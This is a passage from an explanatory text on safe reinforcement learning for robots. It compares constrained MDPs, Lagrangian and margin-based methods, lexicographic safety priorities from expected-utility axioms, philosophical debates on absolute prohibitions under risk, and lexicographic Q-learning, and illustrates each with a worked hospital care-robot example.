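Mestres and colleagues trained each policy five times from different random starts and plotted the share of episodes with at least one violation. On all three humanoid skills, their method broke the constraint much less often than PPO trained on the task reward alone. On walking, it eventually reached a similar reward. For squatting, they also compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO. Their method was safer than both, with better performance than CPO and very similar performance to PPO-Lagrangian.

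Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as their method, as the zero duality gap would suggest, but only when the penalty had the right weight, and that weight varied greatly between tasks. For the drone, PPO already had penalties for entering a safety margin, for being about to enter one and for crashing, yet it still gained more reward by committing more violations. Larger penalties made its training unstable, though according to the paper, better tuning might have helped.

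The trained policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid carried out its skills, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper doesn't give the number of hardware runs, so these demonstrations can't establish a failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails on fewer than 5% of runs takes 59 runs without a failure, or 598 for the care robot's limit of 0.005.

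The length of a run matters too. A drone that leaves its safe set on 5% of ten-second runs has about one chance in a hundred million of staying inside it for an hour, if the runs are independent. A designer who wants a 95% chance of staying safe for an hour needs a δ of about 0.00014 per run. Lin and colleagues avoid choosing a run length. The chance of staying safe for n steps eventually shrinks roughly as Λⁿ, where Λ is at most 1, and they train an emergency controller to make Λ as large as possible. A second controller minimises the task's running cost, assuming the system stays safe.

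### Whom the safe set protects

The humanoid's safe sets constrain its posture to keep it from falling or make it perform the movement properly, so they mainly serve self-maintenance and the task. A humanoid that stays upright is also less likely to fall on someone, but the constraints don't refer to people. The drone's safe set protects the drone and anything it might hit. A person could be one of its moving obstacles, but the reported experiments didn't include people, and a 0.1 m margin would be very small near a person's face.

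A hospital could define one safe set that requires a robot to keep its distance from patients and stay upright. The two requirements would then rank equally, so falling over in an empty corridor would count the same as hitting a patient. With δ = 0.05, getting too close to patients could account for the entire permitted 5%. Separate constraints, which the paper says its method can handle, would let the hospital set a much lower limit for getting too close to patients than for falling.

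### Costs that look lower than they are

Constrained reinforcement learning methods often exceed their cost limits because they underestimate costs, according to Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. When a policy exceeds its limit, the learner seeks the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and these tend to be the ones whose estimates are too low.

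Suppose two ways of passing a patient each cause 10 injuries per thousand trips, but the robot's estimate for each is independently 8 or 12, with equal probability. If the robot picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 8 three times out of four and averages 9, which is below the true rate of 10. With more actions to choose from, the average gets closer to 8. Q-values for earlier states are computed from this estimate, so they inherit the error.

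Gao and colleagues compared the costs learned by CPO and by a Lagrangian method with averages over 1,000 simulated episodes. The learned costs were consistently and significantly too low in every environment shown. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same effect makes rewards look too high. Underestimating costs is more dangerous because it leads the robot into unsafe states that look harmless and have high expected reward.

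Some of their tests come from a line of benchmarks that began with OpenAI's Safety Gym in 2019, a collection of simulated tasks such as reaching a goal without crossing hazards. Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, made PPO-Lagrangian a popular baseline, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gao and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 per episode. By zero constraint violations, they mean that the average cost stayed below 25, so the robot may still have acted unsafely. Even by this standard, the Lagrangian method exceeded the limit in a task where a simulated robot has to run without going too fast.

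The proposed remedy is selective pessimism. The learner keeps a memory of unsafe states it has recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces the extra cost if its estimates exceed the costs it observes. Across four navigation and four running tasks, this greatly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the other methods. Adding the same constant to every cost estimate worked worse. With constants of 3, 5 and 15, the policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did. Pessimism seems to work best when it makes dangerous states look worse than safe ones, since raising every estimate equally gives the robot little information about where to go.

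### Multipliers that react late

Even with accurate costs, a Lagrangian learner can break its limit because the multiplier takes time to respond. The usual update sums past violations, which makes it an integral controller. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the lag, overshoot and repeated swings to this sum.

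Suppose the care robot has a harm limit of 0.005 and a learning rate of 10, but its policy takes ten updates to respond when the multiplier crosses 2.8. The robot then settles into a repeating cycle in which it passes fast for 12 updates, at four times the permitted harm, and then slowly for 60. The average harm is exactly 0.005, so reporting only the average would hide the dangerous periods.

Giving each state its own multiplier can make the swings worse. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that learns these multipliers generalises from hazards to nearby states, so it may also penalise safe ones.

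An existing fix makes the multiplier respond to the current excess and its rate of change, as well as to the running total. But it needs careful tuning, and settings that work on one task often fail on another. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of outside disturbances, such as noise and changes in the policy, and subtract their effect. They also replace the fixed limit during training with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit.

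On a set of simulated benchmarks, this reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%, with competitive rewards. Even the best case left about a quarter of the violations. The falling target also deliberately tolerates some excess early in training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a hospital couldn't let a robot start at 20 injuries per thousand trips and improve gradually.

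### What a safety margin costs

A more direct remedy is to plan with a stricter limit than the real one. The care robot that underestimated by half the harm of passing fast caused 0.00875 injuries per trip under a limit of 0.005. With a planning limit of 0.0033 and the same error, it would have passed fast on one trip in six and caused exactly 0.005 injuries per trip.

Adding a margin loses fewer deliveries when the original limit is loose. If the estimates are right, lowering the limit from 0.005 to 0.004 loses the equivalent of about three deliveries per thousand trips. Lowering it from 0.002 to 0.0015 loses about 190, because the robot then has to wait for a clear corridor half the time.

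*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety margin with a way to account for uncertainty about how the robot moves. The learner samples many models of the robot's movements that fit the data so far, and accepts only policies that stay below a lowered limit in every model. New data rules out some of the models, so the test becomes less strict as the robot learns.

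The margin needed for their proof grows with the square of the run's length. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a model error one hundredth the size of the random noise, the margin is 200, but a run's total cost can't exceed 100. The proof therefore requires a far more accurate model, and drawing enough samples to include one can take a lot of computation. In practice, Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough than the theory requires.

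The experiments used two simulated balancing tasks and a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. In both simulations, the method stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that used only the average model broke the limit. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives and kept learning on the track. Over three repetitions, it improved on that policy and stayed within its limit, whereas a version that relied on the average cost estimate had collisions with higher measured costs.

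The proof also assumes that the learner starts with at least one policy that is safe under every plausible model. For the care robot, this could be waiting for a clear corridor. The method guarantees a near-best result only among policies it can reach from that starting point through a continuous series of safe ones. If passing slowly were safe but every policy between waiting and passing slowly were dangerous, the robot might wait forever.

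In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) value an action at roughly the smaller of two numbers, the task reward it should bring and a safety score based on the worst moment ahead, instead of limiting average cost. When the safety score is smaller, more reward doesn't raise the action's value. They report almost no violations in simulated tests with disturbances chosen to cause trouble. But the designer still has to put safety scores and rewards on a common scale, so the method still depends partly on an exchange rate between them. The choice of scale determines when the robot stops pursuing the task to protect people.

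### When conditions change

All these methods learn about the conditions they encounter in training. To prepare their robots for differences between simulation and reality, Mestres and colleagues varied friction, sensor errors and pushes for the humanoid, and thrust, drag and delays for the drone. This variation helps the robots handle changes the designer thought to include.

Suppose the care robot moves to a ward where patients step into the corridor more often, which doubles the harm of passing to 0.004 when slow and 0.040 when fast. The policy that passes fast on one trip in six now causes 0.010 injuries per trip, twice the limit. Over a thousand trips, that is about ten injuries where the hospital had allowed for five. The robot's behaviour won't change if its network no longer learns, and if its multiplier keeps updating, the robot can respond only to injuries that have already happened.

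A safe set with a wider margin can give an earlier warning. The drone leaves its safe set when it comes within 0.1 m of an obstacle, so its operators can count near misses. If the care robot has 20 near misses for every injury, the hospital would see ten near misses where it expected five after about 50 trips, instead of the thousand it would take to see the same excess in injuries.

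## Strict priority from axioms: one outcome treated as infinitely bad

Every formulation so far lets the care robot cause some extra harm for the sake of deliveries. A weighted sum sets how much extra harm each delivery can justify, and a constrained MDP sets how much harm is allowed overall. A strict priority for human safety allows no extra harm for the sake of deliveries. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out what a designer would have to believe about safety for a strict priority to be the right formulation. They derive the form of the reward from rules that preferences should follow, while the more common approach is to pick a form and then study how it behaves.

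### Four axioms

The rules come from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in the 1940s. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so each of the care robot's four policies is a lottery. The designer compares lotteries in pairs, and the comparisons should satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
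- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If passing slowly is better than passing fast, it is still better when a coin toss decides whether the robot passes at all.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

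Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a designer whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, the utility. The converse also holds, and only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Researchers have used this result to defend giving a robot a single reward.

The continuity axiom rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. It guarantees that at some chance of injury, attempting a delivery is exactly as good as staying idle. Knox and colleagues calculated this kind of break-even point for self-driving cars.

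In 1954 Hausner showed that without Continuity the designer can still rank lotteries by expected utility, but the utility is a vector, a list of numbers compared lexicographically. The first number on which two lotteries differ decides between them. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered this possibility. The paper traces Hausner's theorem to work on ordered vector spaces that he and Wendel published in 1952.

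The scores are less fixed than in the one-number theory. A designer can add any multiple of the safety score to the task score without changing the ranking, because the task score matters only when the safety scores tie. But adding even a tiny fraction of the task score to the safety score can change the ranking.

### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many numbers the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom that, together with Continuity among safe lotteries, reduces it to two. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, which for the care robot is an injury to a person. Call a lottery safe if it has no chance of this outcome. For any safe lotteries p and q, and any ε above 0, the Safety First axiom requires that

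ε · injury + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q.

However good p is and however small ε is, the designer prefers the worst safe lottery to a gamble that includes an injury.

This breaks Continuity. Let p be a certain delivery with nobody hurt and q an idle trip with nobody hurt. The designer ranks p above q and q above an injury, so Continuity requires some mixture of p and an injury to be exactly as good as q. Under Safety First, a mixture with any chance of injury ranks below q. A mixture with no chance of injury is p, which ranks above q, so no mixture meets the requirement. In a weighted sum with w at 300, a mixture with a 1 in 301 chance of injury ties with q, and only an infinite w would reduce that chance to zero.

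An infinite penalty makes all risky options equally bad. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor choosing among three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second 1%, and the third almost none. An infinite penalty multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may prescribe any of them. If utilities are vectors instead, their first components are finite and the third drug ranks highest.

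Safety First compares only safe lotteries with risky ones, and none of the care robot's policies is safe, so the designer needs Independence to extend the axiom to them. Policies A and B both have at least a 0.001 chance of injury. Once the designer removes that common part, A's remainder is a safe lottery and B's still has about a 0.001 chance of injury, so A is better. The same argument works for any two policies with different chances of harm. The robot therefore always has a best option, even when every option carries some risk.

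### Two numbers for each policy

If α is the probability that nobody gets hurt, and u′ is the expected reward on the trips where nobody does, the utility of a policy is

(α − 1, α · u′).

The first number is minus the chance of harm. The second is the expected reward given safety, multiplied by α. Multiplying by α doesn't affect the ranking, because the robot compares second numbers only between policies with the same α.

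For the care robot, assume that all deliveries and robot losses happen on trips without an injury. The reward is still deliveries minus half the losses.

| Policy | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait for a clear corridor | −0.001 | 0.550 |
| B: pass slowly | −0.002 | 0.935 |
| C: pass fast | −0.020 | 0.985 |
| D: stay on the charger | −0.001 | 0.100 |

B and C lose on the first number. A and D tie on it, and A wins on the second, so the robot waits for a clear corridor and delivers on 60% of its trips. The second number combines the task and self-maintenance using an exchange rate. To rank all three goals strictly, the designer needs three numbers. A still wins if the task ranks second, because it delivers more often than D, but D wins if self-maintenance ranks second, because a robot that stays on its charger is never lost.

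### Sequences of actions

A robot makes many choices in a row, so Shakerinava and colleagues add a Memorylessness axiom. Past events don't change the designer's preferences about the future, except that some events end the matter, after which nothing makes any difference. For an event e that isn't of this kind, followed by a sequence τ, the utility is then

(u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ)),

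where u₁ and u₂ are the first and second numbers, r(e) is the reward for the event, and γ(e) is a discount that may vary from event to event. The quantity 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that nobody gets hurt later, so a delivery earns nothing if an injury follows it. The first number has no discount. An injury 100 steps from now therefore counts as much as one now, which removes the difficulty with discounted harm.

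Once the care robot has knocked someone over, every continuation has the same utility, even if the robot hits a second person or blocks the nurse who comes to help. A utility that counts injuries avoids this problem. Martin Smith points out that one death can have the utility (−1, 0) and two deaths (−2, 0). But this approach departs from the single infinitely bad outcome of the Safety First axiom.

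Shakerinava and colleagues call an MDP with vector rewards compared lexicographically a lexicographic MDP. They show that every finite one has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. To prove this, they first find the best attainable safety in each state and delete every action that falls short of it. All policies that use only the remaining actions are equally safe, so what remains is an ordinary MDP with one reward. Such an MDP has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. If there is a third goal, they delete actions again and repeat the argument.

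As stated, the theorem assumes that the discount on every number is below 1, but the safety number has a discount of exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't quite cover the case that motivates the paper. The gap looks easy to close for a finite MDP, because if the robot takes only actions that leave its lowest attainable chance of harm unchanged on average, its actual chance of harm can't exceed that level.

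CMDPs lack this property because they break Independence as well as Continuity. With a harm limit of 0.005, policy B is better than C because C exceeds the limit. But if the robot already chooses B on five trips in six, C is the better choice for the remaining trips, so the best policy randomises. Under a strict order, the robot gains nothing by randomising and must take the safest available action in every situation, including rare ones such as meeting a running child.

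### Constraint, penalty and strict order compared

In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three approaches on a path-finding problem. An agent has to reach a target, and the direct route crosses an unsafe region. Let L be the length of the path and R the length of the part inside the region.

- Constraint: minimise L subject to R ≤ δ.
- Penalty: minimise L + λR.
- Strict order: minimise R, then minimise L among the paths that tie.

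Under the strict order, the agent goes around the region. With the penalty used in the illustration, it takes a shorter path through the region. The constraint can give either path, depending on δ, and agrees with the strict order when δ is zero.

That agreement depends on having a path with no risk. The care robot has no such option, so a limit of zero rules out every policy, while the strict order still ranks A first. The following table compares the formulations on the original numbers and on a version in which D is very slightly safer.

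| Formulation | D's harm is 0.001 | D's harm is 0.00099 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 300 | B | B |
| Weighted sum, w = 400 | A | A |
| Limit of 0.005 | B on 5 trips in 6, C on 1 | B on 5 trips in 6, C on 1 |
| Limit of 0.001 | A | A |
| Limit of 0.0005 | none | none |
| Strict order | A | D |

The choice changes only under the strict order. The robot now stays on its charger, and deliveries drop from 60% to 10% of trips. Over 100,000 trips, this prevents one injury and 10,000 robot losses but gives up 50,000 deliveries. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only with w above 45,000.

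This jump results from giving up Continuity. In the version of the axiom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a wrong option remains wrong if the probabilities change very slightly. Under the strict order, D goes from wrong to required when its harm falls by one in 100,000.

No hospital could measure a difference that small. A gap of 0.00001 would reach two standard errors only after about 80 million trips under each policy. With less data, chance would decide which policy looks safer, and so whether the patients get their medicine. Algorithms that learn a strict order therefore treat nearly equal estimates as ties.

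The result also depends heavily on what the designer counts as harm. Suppose one missed delivery in 10,000 injures a patient who needed the medicine. Counting those injuries adds 0.00004 to the harm of A and 0.00009 to the harm of D, so A is safer again. Asimov's first law included harm through inaction, and a strict order that leaves out such harm can favour a robot that does nothing. Including it helps in this case, but two policies will still almost never have exactly the same risk.

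Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. For the original care robot, any w above 385 gives the same answer as the strict order, but that figure changes with the ward.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

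Philosophers have long debated the same problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody can tell whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong has to decide how much doubt about his guilt is acceptable when shooting him.

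Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that ranks one consideration strictly above another. He finds three possible answers. The first is to tolerate no risk, so that any chance of violating the higher requirement outweighs any amount of the lesser good. The second is to apply the priority only when the violation is certain. The third is to apply it only when the risk exceeds a threshold, and to let large enough benefits justify smaller risks.

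If the priority applies only to violations that are certain to happen, it is useless, since almost nothing is certain. A care robot following this rule could pass a person at high speed, or do something with a 99% chance of injuring someone, if that delivered enough medicine.

If no risk is tolerated, the priority determines every decision. Huemer's example is a donor who believes that a great work of art is worth more than any amount of ordinary welfare. Any art student has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should give everything to art schools and nothing to the poor. The same problem affects a robot that stays on its charger to prevent one injury in 100,000 trips. It can always find another small reduction in risk, and as long as it does, the task has no effect on its decisions.

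How serious this is depends on whether the strict priority was meant to apply to such small differences. Martin Smith observes that many people who would refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches would still drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, although the drive carries a very small risk of killing someone. Either they don't hold the strict priority, or it doesn't cover risks this small. *Absolutism and its Limits* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, 2024) also discusses how to weigh a risk to an innocent life against minor ailments.

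### Small risks add up

The natural reply is to ignore risks below some threshold, which seems to solve the care robot's problem. If the threshold is 0.0015, the risks of A and D, which differ by 0.00001, both count as zero, and the robot chooses A because it does better on the task.

But acts that each stay below the threshold can exceed it together. Suppose the absolutist may shoot a skier who has less than a 5% chance of being innocent, and there are two skiers, each with a 4% chance. Each shot is permitted, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 8%, which is above the threshold. Huemer objects that this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if each of two acts is right whether or not the agent does the other, doing both should be right too.

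A robot repeats its acts far more often than anyone shoots skiers. At a harm of 0.005 a trip, the chance of at least one injury in 200 independent trips is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A hospital that dismisses a 0.005 chance of harm as negligible on every trip accepts a 63% chance of hurting someone over 200 trips. The strict order avoids this inconsistency. If the robot uses the same policy on every trip and the trips are independent, the policy with the lowest chance of harm on one trip also has the lowest chance over 200, which is about 18% for policy A.

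One defence is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer replies that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice, because even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, millions of trials will almost certainly convict someone innocent. If the limit of 0.005 applied to the care robot's whole working life, the robot would reach it in only five trips, even if it always waited for a clear corridor.

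It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If other agents' acts count, one robot may have to stop because another took risks yesterday. If only an agent's own acts count, the standard it must meet depends on its history. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict at 95% certainty, while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. Likewise, two identical robots with different histories could have to treat the same patient differently in the same corridor.

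Another defence limits the risk to each person and ignores the total. If the 200 trips pass 200 different patients, each patient faces a risk of only 0.005, even though someone will probably get hurt. This is closer to how people think about public services, and it preserves some protection for individuals. But it can favour much more harmful options. Suppose one action has a 0.006 chance of injuring a particular patient, and another is certain to injure one patient chosen at random from 300. A limit of 0.005 per person forbids the first and allows the second, although the second causes about 167 times as many injuries on average. Huemer makes the same point with a soldier who is forbidden to shoot a man with a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but is allowed to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random.

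Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give up strict priority. A violation that is certain to happen gets a large but finite weight W, and one with probability p gets p × W. This is the weighted sum again, with W in place of w. It handles small risks smoothly, but the designer has to say how many deliveries an injury is worth.

### Which risks a robot may ignore

Defenders of strict priority have tried to make the threshold more precise. Martin Smith, building on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, begins with a two-step procedure. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each action and discards any with a probability below the threshold. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and compares the actions lexicographically.

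The result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Smith imagines ten million pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and an agent who may ignore any outcome with a chance below one in five million. The chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill is one in ten million, so the agent may ignore it. If ten pills are poisoned, the chance of handing over one of them is one in a million, which is above the threshold. But if the agent treats each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each still has a chance of one in ten million, which is below it.

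The care robot could make the same mistake. Passing a patient fast has a harm of 0.020. If the pass takes 20 seconds and the risk is spread evenly, the chance of an injury in each second is 0.001, below the threshold of 0.0015. A designer who lists injuries second by second would conclude that passing fast is risk-free.

Grouping outcomes that are equally bad doesn't solve the problem. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two and the third three, the outcomes differ in badness and have to be separated again. The agent may then hand over a pill because more lives are at stake. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is worse, since each of the ten million pills then has a negligible probability and the agent has nothing left to compare. Lee-Stronach proposes discarding outcomes that are improbable relative to the most likely one. This always leaves at least one outcome,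 but a finer division can still change the answer.

Smith's own solution uses a different measure, normic risk, to decide which risks are negligible. An outcome has a low normic risk if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need one, such as failed brakes or a person running into the road, but picking one of the ten poisoned pills at random would not. The agent ignores only abnormal outcomes and uses ordinary probabilities to weigh the rest.

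Normic risk doesn't shrink when the agent divides an outcome into more specific ones. If someone could easily get hurt when the robot passes fast, an injury in the seventh second needs no more explanation than an injury at any other time. Small risks don't add up either. "X or Y happens" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if each of 200 accidents is abnormal enough to ignore, the possibility that at least one happens can be ignored too.

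This makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't prevent injuries. Suppose a kind of accident needs a special explanation every time and happens once in 10,000 trips. A fleet of robots that makes a million trips will injure about 100 people this way, and the rule will have allowed each robot to ignore the possibility on every trip. Before a robot could use the rule, the designer would also have to decide how abnormal each kind of accident is, and those judgments would determine which injuries the robot tries to prevent.

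## Learning a strict priority: lexicographic Q-learning and policy gradients

A strict order is easy to apply when someone knows how dangerous every policy is. A robot that learns from experience has only estimates, and two estimates are almost never equal, so it would hardly ever get past comparing safety to consider the task. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) deal with this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by treating nearly equal values as ties. Their first kind of algorithm learns Q-values and uses them to filter actions, and their second adjusts the policy directly using Lagrange multipliers.

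### Filtering actions in rank order

The value-based algorithm keeps a separate Q-function for each goal. To choose an action, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It lists all the actions available in its current state.
2. It finds the best Q-value for human safety and drops every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance τ.
3. It repeats this for the task among the actions that are left, and then for self-maintenance.
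4. It picks at random from whatever remains.

Now and then it skips the filters and tries a random action, so that it keeps learning about all of them.

For the care robot, we can treat the four policies as four actions at the start of a trip, with minus the chance of harm as the Q-value for safety. If the Q-values are exact and τ is tiny, the safety filter leaves A (wait for a clear corridor) and D (stay on the charger). The task filter then drops D, leaving only A, so the Q-values for self-maintenance don't affect the choice.

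After each step, the robot updates the Q-value for goal i as follows:

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α (r_i + γ_i max Q_i(s′, a′)).

α is the learning rate, and r_i and γ_i are the reward and discount factor for that goal. The maximum covers only the actions in the next state s′ that pass the filters for the higher goals, whereas ordinary Q-learning includes every action. Without this restriction, the value of turning into the corridor would include the reward for a delivery that the robot could only make by rushing past a patient later, which the safety filter will forbid.

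Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed the same algorithm in 1998 with a tolerance of zero, but they didn't prove that it converges to the right policy. Skalse and colleagues prove this one goal at a time. No filter affects the Q-values for the top goal, so they converge as in ordinary Q-learning. Once these values are accurate enough, the safety filter keeps the same actions from then on, and the task becomes an ordinary learning problem with fewer actions. The same argument applies to the third goal.

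### Five conditions, one of them misprinted

The theorem guarantees convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often.
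- The tolerance is above zero and smaller than the smallest gap between the true Q-values of two actions.

The fourth condition means the robot has to keep trying dangerous actions. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms don't guarantee safety during learning, only a safe policy at the end. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes ways around this, such as masking, where a separate check removes unsafe actions before the robot can take them. The policy can then keep learning from the remaining actions, but someone has to know beforehand which actions are unsafe.

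The fifth condition has a different problem. In symbols, it reads

0 < τ < min |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a′)|,

where q_i is the true Q-value and the minimum covers every goal, every state and every pair of different actions. If two actions tie exactly anywhere, the minimum is zero and no tolerance qualifies. A and D tie on harm, so the theorem as printed doesn't cover the care robot. It covers only problems without ties, in which safety alone picks a single action in every state and the lower goals never have a say.

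Skalse and colleagues repeat the condition in the appendix in a more general form, with the same minimum. But they later consider two actions with exactly equal values and warn that a tolerance that shrinks too quickly might wrongly separate them, so they clearly meant to allow ties. Their proof works if the minimum leaves out tied pairs, because accurate estimates of tied actions will differ by less than τ and estimates of the others by more. On this reading, any tolerance between 0 and 0.001 is right for the care robot, since 0.001 is the gap in harm between A and B (pass slowly).

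Even so, the designer has to know the smallest gap before the robot has learned anything, which is why Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong. The condition can also be stricter than a hospital would want. If D's harm is 0.00099 instead of 0.001, the tolerance has to be below 0.00001, and the theorem then guarantees that the robot will learn to stay on its charger. Most hospitals would prefer a tolerance of 0.0005, with which the robot would keep delivering medicine and cause one more injury per 100,000 trips, but the theorem no longer applies at that tolerance.

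### Too little tolerance and too much

Suppose the robot estimates harm from 10,000 trips under each policy. A and D should each cause injuries to about ten people, but by chance the two counts will be equal in only about 9% of such tests. In about 46%, D will have fewer injuries, and a robot with no tolerance will then stay on the charger rather than wait for a clear corridor. Whether it delivers medicine on 60% of trips or 10% therefore depends on chance.

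A tolerance fixes this but can let in more dangerous policies:

| Tolerance on harm | Policies that count as equally safe | Choice | Harm | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, true values | A, D | A | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 0, estimated values | usually only one of A and D | A or D, by luck | 0.001 | 0.60 or 0.10 |
| 0.0005, true values | A, D | A | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 0.0015, true values | A, B, D | B | 0.002 | 0.95 |
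| 0.02, true values | all four | C | 0.020 | 0.99 |

With a tolerance of 0.0015, the robot ranks safety first but still doubles the number of injuries. Some designers would choose this deliberately, since B delivers so much more. The tolerance then acts as slack, setting how much safety the robot can give up, as well as protecting against noise. The algorithm uses one number for both purposes, so a designer who widens it because the estimates are noisy also allows the robot to give up more safety.

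Even with the right tolerance, the filter needs accurate estimates. At a tolerance of 0.0005, halfway between zero and the gap, the robot must make about 50,000 trips under each policy before the noise is small enough for the filter to keep both A and D and reject B most of the time. If the robot made those trips among real patients, it would injure about 1,200 people, 1,000 of them while trying out C (pass fast).

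When the scale of the rewards is unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest making the tolerance a fraction of the best Q-value. For the care robot, 5% of 0.001 is 0.00005, which excludes policy B but is much too small to cover the noise. A fractional tolerance also allows the most extra harm in the most dangerous situations. If the safest action in an emergency has a 0.2 chance of injuring someone, a 5% tolerance allows another 0.01, which is ten times the total harm of policy A.

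### Small concessions at every step

A tolerance applies to each choice, and a robot makes many choices on a trip. The Q-value of a slightly riskier action assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible from then on, so the filter judges every concession as if it were the only one. But the robot may make another at the next step, and another after that. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in safety can reach, but in the long run not exceed,

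τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.1 overall, just as the philosophers' negligible risks added up. This could raise a robot's chance of hurting someone from 0.001 to 0.101, about a hundredfold increase. Their one-state example, in which the robot gives up the full tolerance at every step, shows that the bound can't be improved in general. To keep the total loss at 0.001, the designer needs a tolerance of 0.00001, and the robot's estimates must be even more precise than that.

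This result doesn't need the fifth condition, so it holds for any tolerance, but it covers only the top two goals, and the outcome for the third can be much worse. Suppose the care robot has a fifth policy with a harm of 0.0012, a delivery rate of 0.61 and a robot loss of 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.0005, this policy passes the safety filter and beats A on deliveries. It is slightly less safe than A and slightly better at the task, both within the bound, but the hospital loses its robot on half of trips instead of a tenth.

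Learning the task over a wider set of actions can only raise its value, so the bound holds for this second goal. The same argument doesn't extend to the third goal, because the extra actions could raise or lower its value. The bound also doesn't show that the policy converges. The robot might keep switching between two actions whose values differ by almost exactly the tolerance, though Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely.

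### A limit found by the learner

The second kind of algorithm doesn't compare actions one by one. It represents the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and changes the parameters in the direction that improves the goals. The learning has a stage for each goal:

1. Improve human safety until it stops improving, and record the level reached.
2. Improve the task, while keeping safety within a small tolerance of its recorded level.
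3. Improve self-maintenance, while keeping both safety and the task near their recorded levels.

Each stage after the first is a constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier for every higher goal. The learner finds each limit itself, whereas a CMDP needs the limit set in advance. If a hospital sets a harm limit of 0.0005 but the lowest achievable harm is 0.001, the CMDP has no solution. This learner finds the minimum of 0.001 and uses it as the limit. The tolerance now applies to the policy's total expected harm, so it doesn't compound from step to step. It must stay above zero during training so that some policy can do strictly better than the constraints require, and it shrinks towards zero as training continues.

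To save time, Skalse and colleagues run all the stages at once, at different speeds. Safety learns fastest, the multiplier that protects it more slowly, and the task more slowly still. The whole procedure then amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change during training. With two goals, the weight on safety relative to the task is

β₁/β₂ + λ,

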